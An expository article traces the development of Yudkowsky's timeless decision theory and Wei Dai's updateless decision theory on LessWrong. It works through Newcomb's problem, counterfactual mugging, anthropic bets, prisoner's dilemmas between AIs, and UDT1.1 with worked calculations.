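# Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory

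## Newcomb's problem and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. In most modern versions, the agent maximizes expected utility. It assigns each possible outcome a number for how much it values that outcome, multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each available act, and chooses the act with the highest total. Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, and the disagreement matters most when someone else can predict what the agent will do.

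Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are responses to that disagreement, and both emerged on the web forum LessWrong in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), proposed TDT. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed UDT. Under both theories, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its own decision computation.

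In July 2009 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that he had a timeless decision theory and listed several problems it could not solve, but he did not explain the theory. Dai published the first outline of UDT on 13 August, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai also asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the product of two large numbers. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a summary for readers who already had the background. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) then gave the full theory in more than a hundred pages.

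### Three test cases

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor, called Omega on LessWrong, has already studied the agent and left. Omega put the million in box B if it foresaw one-boxing, and put nothing in it if it foresaw two-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time.

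Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. One-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, so an EDT agent values it at 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that box B is empty, so the agent values it at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.

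Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Omega has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, Omega foresees this, and the agent usually gets only $1,000.

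In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, CDT does better than EDT. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, lung cancer, and the agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because abstaining would give up a pleasure without affecting the lesion.

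Yudkowsky replaces cigarettes with chewing gum, since real smoking does cause cancer. In his version, gum protects against throat abscesses, but one gene makes its carriers both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89 percent of those who chew die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Among non-carriers the figures are 8 and 11 percent, so chewing is better for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of chewers carry the gene and only 10 percent of abstainers do. An EDT agent then calculates a death rate of about 81 percent for chewers and 20 percent for abstainers, so it doesn't chew, even though chewing would lower its risk. A CDT agent uses the same probability of carrying the gene for both acts, say one half. It calculates a death rate of 48.5 percent if it chews and 55 percent if it doesn't, so it chews.

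Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that once an agent notices its craving for gum, chewing gives it no further bad news. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended this reasoning to agents that cannot observe their cravings, and concluded that an EDT agent would then also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The defence therefore does not help anyone who wants to chew the gum and still collect the million.

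In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a traveller is stranded in a desert. In Yudkowsky's version, a selfish driver who judges character well would have to spend $20 on food and petrol to bring the traveller to town, and will do so only if the traveller is going to pay $100 on arrival. Once rescued, a CDT agent would refuse to pay because paying would have no good effects. An EDT agent would also refuse, because it would already know that it was safe and paying would bring no good news. The driver foresees the refusal and leaves either agent in the desert.

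Yudkowsky counts two-boxing, abstaining and refusing to pay as losses because he judges a theory by what its followers get. An agent that one-boxed, smoked and paid would do better over the three cases than a follower of either theory. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that an agent cannot consistently one-box and smoke, since in both problems a background fact determines the large prize and the agent decides only about the small one. Yudkowsky replies that a CDT agent would accept a binding promise to one-box if offered it before Omega's prediction, because the promise causes Omega to fill the box, but would decline a binding promise not to smoke, because that promise doesn't affect the lesion. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards, and TDT is an attempt to build that difference into the calculation an agent makes when it chooses.

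### Causal graphs and surgery

TDT takes its formal methods from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs represent variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows. In the example that Yudkowsky borrows, the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. Someone who sees wet pavement should raise their probability that it is raining, but someone who wets the pavement with a bucket of water should not. Pearl calculates the effect of the bucket by performing "surgery" on the "wet" node. He cuts every arrow that leads into the node, sets it to "wet", and follows the consequences along the remaining arrows. The pavement becomes slippery, and the probability of rain does not change.

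In this notation, EDT and CDT both add up the utility u(x) of each outcome x, weighted by a probability, and differ only in which probability they use. EDT uses p(x | a), the probability of x given the observation that the agent does a, while CDT uses p(x | do(a)), the probability of x after surgery has set the act to a. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent cuts the arrows that lead into its own physical act, which also removes the link between that act and Omega's prediction.

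### A node for the computation

Causal graphs also imply that if an observer knows everything upstream of two nodes and has seen nothing downstream of them, learning the value of one should give no further information about the other. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* presents a case where this fails. Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to compute 123 × 456. An observer has inspected both machines completely but has not done the multiplication. On a standard causal graph, the two displays should now be independent. Yet if the observer learns that the Mars display shows 56,088, the observer will expect the same number on Venus before any signal could have travelled between the planets.

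The 2010 paper shows why this matters with a bet on two other calculators, both set to compute 678 × 987. An observer learns that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and gives each an even chance. If the displays were independent, there would be a one in four chance that the first showed 669,186 and the second showed 669,168, so a ticket paying $100 on that combination would be worth $25. The ticket is actually worth less than ten cents, because both calculators are computing the same product and will almost certainly show the same answer.

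To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each display. The node behaves like an ordinary hidden cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, an observer would treat the displays as evidence about the true product, just as symptoms are evidence about a disease. The node represents the observer's ignorance of a mathematical fact, which follows the same rules of dependence as ignorance of a physical cause. Yudkowsky does not claim that the product exists somewhere and acts on the machines.

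TDT then treats the agent's decision as the output of a computation too. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a mind that runs on a computer. Omega copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the choice, and fills box B or leaves it empty according to what the copy does. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. For an observer who knows Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. but has not worked out his decision, the two choices are still correlated, as the calculators' outputs were. The graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to the original's act and the copy's act. A CDT agent in Andy's position performs surgery only on the 8 a.m. act, and so evaluates a world in which one computation gives two different answers. A TDT agent performs surgery on the computation's node, which changes both acts together.

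*Ingredients* states the rule in one sentence, which begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Its formula, in slightly tidier notation, is:

**argmax_A Σ_O Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)**

- **A** is an available action, and **argmax_A** picks the action for which the rest of the expression is largest.
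- **O** is a possible outcome, **Utility(O)** is its value to the agent, and **Σ_O** adds up over all outcomes.
- **□→** marks a counterfactual. P(X = x □→ Y | Z) is the probability, worked out on the graph, that surgery setting node X to x leads to Y, given Z.
- **This computation** is the computation that is evaluating the formula. The formula refers to its own output, by the kind of self-reference that Kurt Gödel used in logic. Because the surgery simply assumes an output, the agent does not have to run the formula inside itself without end.
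- **Rest of universe** stands for the facts the agent holds fixed.

Before performing surgery on the causal graph, the agent conditions on what it knows about the starting state of its own computation. Its choice then gives no evidence about what shaped the agent, such as genes or upbringing. The agent sets the output node to each action in turn, follows the arrows downstream, adds up the utilities, and returns the action with the highest total.

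In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction is downstream of the output node, so the TDT agent calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and it takes one. The EDT agent calculates the same payoffs, but without surgery on the causal graph. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from the computation to the lesion, so the probability of cancer is the same for both acts and the agent smokes. In the hitchhiker case, the driver's forecast is downstream of the node, so setting the node to "refuse" leads to a world in which the agent is still in the desert, and the agent pays. This last result is less secure than it looks, because the agent is already in town when it considers that world, and the formula does not specify whether "rest of universe" includes its arrival.

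Yudkowsky also argues that TDT gives better forecasts than CDT. Suppose Omega has filled box B on 63 of the last 100 occasions. A CDT agent that treats its choice as independent of the prediction may believe that box B has a 63 percent chance of being full even as it takes both boxes. Suppose there is also a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays five for one if box B is full. The bet looks excellent to this agent, but the agent will nearly always lose it. A CDT agent can avoid the mistake only by knowing its choice in advance. A TDT agent's forecast for each option already matches what experience would show.

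### Reflective consistency

The case for TDT rests on reflective consistency as well as on how much money agents win. Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent when an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. A CDT agent that expects to meet Omega tomorrow and can rewrite its own code today will calculate that rewriting itself to one-box causes Omega to fill the box, so it will choose to stop following CDT in such cases.

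EDT has a similar defect, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda. An experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas at random. Chocolate Soda creates an undetectable desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. Vanilla Soda creates a desire for vanilla, and its drinkers receive no such payment. Eating vanilla ice cream pays $1,000 whichever soda the subject drank. For each flavour, 90 percent of the subjects who choose it drank the matching soda. After the drink, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before the drink, committing to a flavour is no evidence about the soda, so the agent values chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000 and would rather commit to vanilla.

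No algorithm can be reflectively consistent in every conceivable situation. If a powerful being threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks options in alphabetical order, a sensible agent will rewrite itself to do so, but this doesn't mean its old algorithm was flawed. Yudkowsky therefore limits the claim for TDT to "decision-determined" problems, where the payoff may depend on what the agent decides, or would be predicted to decide, but not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined if we drop Nozick's original rule that Omega leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. CDT is reflectively consistent on a narrower class, the "action-determined" problems, where the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed.

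Causal theorists can dispute the choice of class. Gibbard and Harper held that if a predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich, and that this shows nothing about what is rational. James Joyce, who also defends CDT, imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who envies a one-boxer named Irene. Joyce argues that Rachel may wish she were Irene's type, because Irene had better options, and still think that anyone in front of the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky replies that Omega cares only about Irene's decision, and would have paid Rachel for the same decision whatever her reasons. He adds that Parfit's driver just wants $100 and has no wish to reward irrationality. This reply is a good answer to the charge that such problems are rigged. It is weaker against Joyce, who grants that one-boxers get richer but denies that this settles which act is rational once the box is full.

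A further argument against CDT is stronger because it concerns information the agent would refuse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Omega will fill box B only after watching the choice. A CDT agent then takes one box, since the expected gain of $100,000 exceeds the $1,000 it gives up. Omega foresees this, so it also puts the million in the box when it fills it before the choice. Before Omega makes any prediction, a friend offers to tell the agent whether Omega will fill the box before or after the choice. The agent should pay the friend to keep quiet, because it would probably learn that Omega will fill the box before the choice, and it knows it would then take both boxes and get only $1,000.

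### What Yudkowsky left open

*Ingredients* claims that TDT, correctly set up, solves 95 percent of the Newcomb-like problems that Yudkowsky had seen in the literature. Setting it up correctly requires drawing a graph of the problem, and he had no general method for doing so. He lists several kinds of relation that he could not yet handle, including computations that depend on other computations, computations that are only uncertainly correlated, and computations that reason about others without simulating them. An agent in the world would have to find the structure that the story supplies in a philosopher's puzzle. In his defence, Yudkowsky points out that CDT also takes its counterfactual probabilities as given, and explains less about where they come from.

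The 2010 paper narrows few of these gaps. It offers no way to set prior probabilities over the results of computations, beyond asking a human mathematician. Where Omega predicts well without running an exact copy of the agent, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to Omega's prediction and calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for mathematical facts. If A implies B and B implies C, knowing that A is true settles C, whereas knowing the first event in a chain of uncertain physical causes leaves the last one uncertain. Yudkowsky also describes the decision procedure only in words, postponing the formal algorithm because it needs extra steps he had yet to justify.

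Yudkowsky could also say little in general about agents whose choices depend on one another's reasoning, although he expected two TDT agents to cooperate in a symmetrical Prisoner's Dilemma. He had no general theory that would make an agent pay in the counterfactual mugging. *Ingredients* suggests that Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, may have solved that problem.

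## Counterfactual mugging and Dai's theory without updating, 2009

Five months before Dai outlined UDT, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009) presented the problem that TDT could not solve. Omega tells an agent that a fair coin it just tossed landed tails, so it is asking the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent knows that Omega is honest and predicts well.

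Before the toss, it is better to be an agent that would pay. Such an agent loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time, so it expects 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that would refuse expects $0. Anyone who knew about the game in advance could commit to paying by signing a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 for refusing Omega. Nesov's agent can't do this because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. He also removes two easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying can't be an investment in future rounds. And if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, the coin fell tails in nearly all of them, so few of the agent's other selves collect the $10,000.

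Under Yudkowsky's original statement of TDT, the agent refuses to pay. It holds fixed what it already knows, including that the coin landed tails, before it considers setting its output to each option. Setting the output to "pay" changes Omega's prediction, but Omega pays nothing on tails, whatever it predicted. The agent is therefore choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing.

Yudkowsky had included a version with larger stakes, $1,000 against $1,000,000, in his July list of unsolved problems. He thought the agent should pay, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. He later attributed TDT's failure to the agent's probabilities. Even an agent that cares about the heads world will ignore it after learning that the coin fell tails, because it then assigns that world almost no probability.

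### Dai's algorithm

Dai's solution, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), was to leave the probabilities as they were before the toss. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that records all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return an output string, Y, and Dai asks what S should be.

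Dai starts from the consequences of S returning one output instead of another. Any program that calls S with input X receives that output. The choice also affects programs that never call S. If another subroutine always returns the same output as S, or always returns the first bit of S's output, then fixing S's output also fixes that subroutine's output. He treats the physical universe as another program that contains S. An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in can have preferences about a list of these world programs.

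The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The designer gives S a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over their execution histories, E1, E2, E3 and so on. An execution history records what happens when a program runs.
2. S receives the input X.
3. For each possible output Y, S supposes that it returns Y on input X, and estimates the probability P_Y of every combination of histories.
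4. S returns Y*, the output with the highest expected utility.

In symbols:

**Y\* = argmax_Y Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)**

The probabilities P_Y come from a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition subroutine", and he does not say how it works. The subroutine has to estimate facts that S cannot compute exactly, such as whether Omega's prediction will match S's output. If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a separate utility for each world, multiplied by that world's original probability, which S never revises.

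Dai models the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. Omega asks for money on heads in his code, so the description here swaps heads and tails to match Nesov's version. On tails, the program subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100" for the input "tails". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction routine to predict what S would return for "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

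| Output of S for "tails" | Final balance on tails | Final balance on heads | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Although S has received the input "tails", the heads world still counts for half of the total, because the prediction made there depends on what S returns for "tails". Paying costs $50 in expectation, so returning "give $100" is worthwhile even if Omega is imperfect, provided it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

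### Learning without an explicit update

Dai's second example shows how his algorithm reproduces ordinary Bayesian prediction. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the balls. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, all with equal weight.

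Suppose the first two balls are red. A Bayesian would discard every order that starts differently and give the next ball a 3/8 probability of being red, because three of the remaining eight balls are red. S gets the same answer without discarding any orders. There are 806,400 orders that begin with two reds, and the world program runs S to get a prediction after "red, red" only in these. The next ball is red in 302,400 of them and white in 504,000. S chooses the prediction q that maximizes 302,400 × log₂ q + 504,000 × log₂(1 − q), so q is 3/8. The other 2,822,400 orders add the same amount to the total whatever q is, so they don't affect which q is best.

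In the sample run that Dai prints, the predictions begin 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, which are the proportions of red balls left at each stage. The final score is −7.98, the base-2 logarithm of 1/252, which is the chance of any particular sequence of five reds and five whites. The predictions are therefore consistent with one another, as Bayesian predictions should be.

Updating is therefore a safe shortcut when the worlds that the evidence excludes do not depend on the agent's answer. This is true of the urn but not of the mugging, because the heads world contains a prediction of what the agent does on tails.

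Dai acknowledged that the theory still needed an account of logical uncertainty and a way to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. He called its use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder. He also proposed that the list of worlds include every mathematical structure by default. The physicist Max Tegmark had suggested that all such structures exist physically, and Dai thought a general decision theory should allow for this. With that default, both open problems would have to be solved for all of mathematics.

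### Yudkowsky's response and the question of credit

In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky congratulated Dai and wrote that treating a decision as the output of a logical program was the "key insight" behind his own theory, TDT. He added that the counterfactual mugging was outside the class of problems TDT covered. Dai asked whether he had read the passage about not updating, and Yudkowsky admitted he had somehow skipped it.

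After more thought, Yudkowsky saw an argument that might require accepting Dai's answer. An agent that expects counterfactual muggings will want to be an agent that pays. Dai had presented a simple-looking algorithm that does pay, so unless someone found a simpler one, "we may have to accept it". Yudkowsky had argued for TDT in much the same way. The argument is strongest for an agent that expects to be mugged, but even a CDT agent would commit to paying if it heard about the game before Omega made any prediction. The theories therefore differ only on what an agent should do if it had no warning.

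Yudkowsky first credited the puzzle to Gary Drescher. Dai corrected him, saying that Nesov had devised both the puzzle and its updateless solution. Dai claimed credit only for understanding Nesov and restating the idea more clearly. Nesov saw little new in the idea, which he regarded as ordinary expected utility maximization applied to a whole strategy instead of a single decision. Drescher then replied in the thread that his book, *Good and Real*, contains a related case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent should give up the $1,000 even though the large box is empty. He thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly. Steve Rayhawk wrote that he and Anna Salamon had noticed a similar rule about four months before Nesov's post. They had not written it up properly, partly because it did not explain how to reason about unknown mathematical facts or about algorithms that refer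 to each other's outputs.

### The anthropic price

Yudkowsky called the new theory "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". He worried about anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from which of several observers one is. In his example, someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, one copy of the agent wakes up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) wake up in green ones. The agent wakes up and sees that its room is red.

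If the agent thinks of itself as a random member of the group of copies, it will be almost certain that the coin fell tails, since on heads nearly every copy sees green. An agent that follows Dai's algorithm will bet as if the chance were 50 percent, because the two worlds have equal weight and exactly one copy in each receives the input "red". The copies in green rooms receive a different input, so they don't affect the best response to "red".

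One way to justify these odds is the Self-Indication Assumption, under which a world becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. The assumption favours heads by a factor of a googolplex plus one, which exactly offsets the low probability of being in a red room if the coin lands heads. It is controversial because it also strongly favours any theory that implies enormous numbers of observers. Yudkowsky thought the alternative was to reject anthropic reasoning altogether, and he could not yet say what an agent that behaved like this believed.

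In September 2009 he turned the problem into a bet. The coin is now an unknown binary digit of pi. On heads, 18 copies of the agent wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. An experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a deal. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The copies care about one another equally.

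A copy that wakes up in a green room and updates assigns heads a probability of 90 percent. It values the deal at 0.9 × (18 × $1 − 2 × $3) + 0.1 × (2 × $1 − 18 × $3) = $5.60, so it says yes. Before the experiment, when heads has a probability of 50 percent, the same agent values a policy of saying yes at 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so it wants its copies to refuse. An agent following Dai's theory uses the second calculation throughout. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that updates on anthropic evidence will rewrite itself to stop doing so.

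He found this conclusion hard to accept too. Without anthropic reasoning, he saw no way to reject the idea that he was a Boltzmann brain, a mind briefly assembled by random fluctuations in an otherwise lifeless universe. Dai answered that an updateless agent would not need to settle whether it was a Boltzmann brain or an ordinary one. It would regard itself as both, and would base its choices on the ordinary brains' situation because its decisions can do far more good there.

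A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh then showed that the bet does not require copies. Twenty people draw marbles from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse, and everyone who draws green votes on the same deal. Yudkowsky agreed that anyone who draws green should be 90 percent confident that the bucket is mostly green. Yet the group does better if its members agree beforehand to vote no. Each person's belief is correct, but each uses it wrongly by acting as if the whole result depended on one vote.

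The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to correct the mistake and keep the update, which Yudkowsky reported using an example with paperclips. Suppose a unanimous yes vote creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. A green-room agent that takes full responsibility for the result expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 paperclips. If it divides responsibility among the voters, it counts 1/18 of the gain on heads and 1/2 of the loss on tails, and expects 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1. It therefore refuses the bet, as it would have wanted to before the experiment. Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion, but it shows that no one has to abandon anthropic beliefs because of the bet alone.

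*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) also treats belief and choice as separate. An agent could decline to update on its own existence and still choose according to its current beliefs. An agent that always follows the best policy according to its prior will make the same choices whichever anthropic rule it uses to form its beliefs. Dai's theory is therefore easier to accept as a rule for choosing than as a claim about what an agent should believe.

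### Should the agent pay?

The obvious objection to paying is that the coin has already landed. Nesov stresses that the agent gains nothing by giving up the $100 and will never see the $10,000. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* replied by imagining that the coin had landed the other way and Omega told the agent it would have received $10,000 if it had been willing to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays, which requires paying when the coin lands tails.

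A critic can accept all of this except the last step, just as Joyce's two-boxer can envy one-boxers and still take both boxes. The critic has a stronger case here than in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars, whereas someone who pays Omega on tails always leaves $100 poorer. The $4,950 average includes the heads world, and the dispute is over whether that world should still count. Defenders of paying answer that anyone thinking about the puzzle today has not yet seen a coin fall and can tell which policy is better. This is a good reason to adopt the policy now, but Nesov's agent had no chance to adopt it before the coin fell.

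Another commenter offered a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, at $100 each, and one of them must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see Bob again and may want more such favours, and Nesov designed his puzzle to exclude reasons of this kind for paying. Bob would also presumably have handed over the prize without first predicting whether you would repay him.

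Chris Leong and a contributor called cousin_it later proposed a symmetrical game that makes a stronger case against ignoring excluded possibilities. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay on both sides makes $9,900 for certain. An agent that disregards the side that did not come up makes nothing, so ignoring excluded possibilities can lead to a certain loss. The game does not settle Nesov's puzzle, however. An agent might pay in the symmetrical game because its choice on heads is a good guide to its choice on tails, and so to the money it is about to receive, whereas an agent asked to pay in Nesov's puzzle will receive nothing.

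Another objection concerns which worlds to include in Dai's calculation, rather than the method itself. A commenter imagined No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, while refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If the agent is equally likely to meet either being, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475.

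Yudkowsky replied that he would collect No-mega's money only if No-mega predicted what he would do after learning that No-mega existed. Others pointed out that in the puzzle Omega is standing in front of the agent, so No-mega can be ignored. Only an agent that updates can say this, because the same reasoning would let an updateless agent ignore the heads world. A better reply is that a third being, who rewards people for being willing to pay Omega, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out and only Omega's offer matters. This reply works only if the agent's original probabilities are balanced in that way, and in Dai's theory the agent's designer chooses those probabilities.

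## Coordination, policy selection and logical uncertainty, 2009 to 2016

Yudkowsky and Dai disagreed most sharply about the prisoner's dilemma when it is played once by strangers who cannot check each other's source code. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs Dai used, each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A TDT agent cooperates if it knows that its opponent runs the same computation, because the output of that computation determines both moves.

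### Cooperation between strangers

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagined Omega asking two people to each design an AI. The AIs face some single-player problems and then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer receives whatever their AI scores. Dai argued that each designer would want an AI that defects, because the two designers think independently and neither can prove what they have built. He said that if TDT did not allow defection here, the designers would add an exception to it or use another theory.

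Yudkowsky replied that Dai's own argument assumed a logical correlation, since Dai could not predict that almost any designer would choose defection unless designers tend to reason alike. He added that if the first three exchanges between distant civilizations all ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the same of the fourth, although nothing physical connects them. He also denied that TDT agents cooperate with everyone, saying that they cooperate only if doing so makes the opponent's cooperation sufficiently more likely.

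Let r be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent does, and s the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent defects. With Dai's payoffs, cooperating is worth 5r and defecting is worth 6s + (1 − s) = 1 + 5s, so the agent should cooperate only if r exceeds s by more than 0.2. If the opponent's choice is independent of the agent's, r equals s and the agent defects.

Dai doubted that real agents would often meet such a condition. He thought that evolution could not have produced TDT and that many AI designers would never adopt it. A designer could also pretend to adopt it, secretly build a defector and exploit everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that this trick works only while it is rare and unexpected, because TDT agents who expect many such cheats will defect too. By the end, much of their disagreement was about how common each kind of reasoner is, and both suggested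 leaving that estimate to an AI.

### Who moves first?

On the day Yudkowsky published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai posted a comment describing a game that he thought TDT would lose. Omega has two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. A participant submits a third AI, whose source code Omega shows to the other two. Two of the three then play a prisoner's dilemma, and Omega's AIs do not know which opponent they are facing.

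If the participant submits a CDT agent, which always defects, each of Omega's TDT agents has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent or the CDT agent. Cooperating gives it an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, the other TDT agent defects too, so it gets 1 against either opponent. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT agent gets 6 when it plays. If the participant had submitted a TDT agent, all three would have cooperated and it would have got 5. Even a participant who follows TDT should therefore submit a CDT agent, and one who had to play in person would want to stop following TDT before the game. Dai concluded that TDT was not reflectively consistent.

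Yudkowsky replied that the game was outside the class of problems TDT covered, because the payoffs depend on how one agent's decision responds to another's. He also questioned the result, since Omega's AIs could adopt a rule of defecting whenever the third player is a CDT agent. That would leave the third player with a payoff of 1 and give the participant a reason to submit a TDT agent instead. Dai's calculation assumes that the participant's choice comes logically first, so that the others must take it as given.

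Yudkowsky compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If nobody chose what to write, the cardboard does move first, since it responds to nothing. But a participant who picks it because the TDT agents will cooperate is already responding to them. This is a good reply to a scheming participant, but it does not cover a case that another commenter raised, in which a child called Bob is born into a population of TDT agents with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT. Bob prospers by defecting, and nobody chose his theory by anticipating how the others would respond. Yudkowsky could only say that winning this way does not make a player more rational.

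Dai suggested that computing power might determine the logical order of moves. If A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, then B moves first, because A has to take B's decision as given. Yudkowsky objected that moving second seemed a disadvantage, and that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power. In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver who moves second must swerve if the opponent has thrown away the steering wheel. Commenters pointed out that moving second is an advantage in rock-paper-scissors. Yudkowsky regarded logical order as the main gap in his theory.

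### The copies game and UDT1.1

In February 2010 Dai found a counterexample to his own theory. The two agents in it have the same source code and the same goals, so neither has reason to distrust the other. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or option B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

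UDT1, Dai's 2009 version, looks for the best output for the input it has received. Copy 1 must therefore work out what its own choice implies about copy 2's. If it assumes they will choose the same option, A and B both appear to be worth nothing, and whichever it chooses, copy 2 chooses the same and they get nothing. If it assumes they will choose different options, A and B both appear to be worth $10, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so again they get nothing.

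Dai's solution, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies. There are four:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 are equally good, but both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they select policy 3, each copy looks up its number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B. Under UDT1.1, each copy breaks a tie between policies that already assign the copies their separate roles, rather than between actions as in UDT1.

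A defender of UDT1 can blame the mathematical intuition subroutine, the component that estimates what follows from each output. If copy 1's subroutine predicted that copy 2 would choose B regardless, and copy 2's predicted that copy 1 would choose A regardless, UDT1 would win and both predictions would be true. But the subroutine would then have assigned the roles before UDT1 made any choice. When readers proposed ways to win the game, Dai answered that winning was easy and that he was asking whether an algorithm could win by considering logical correlations alone.

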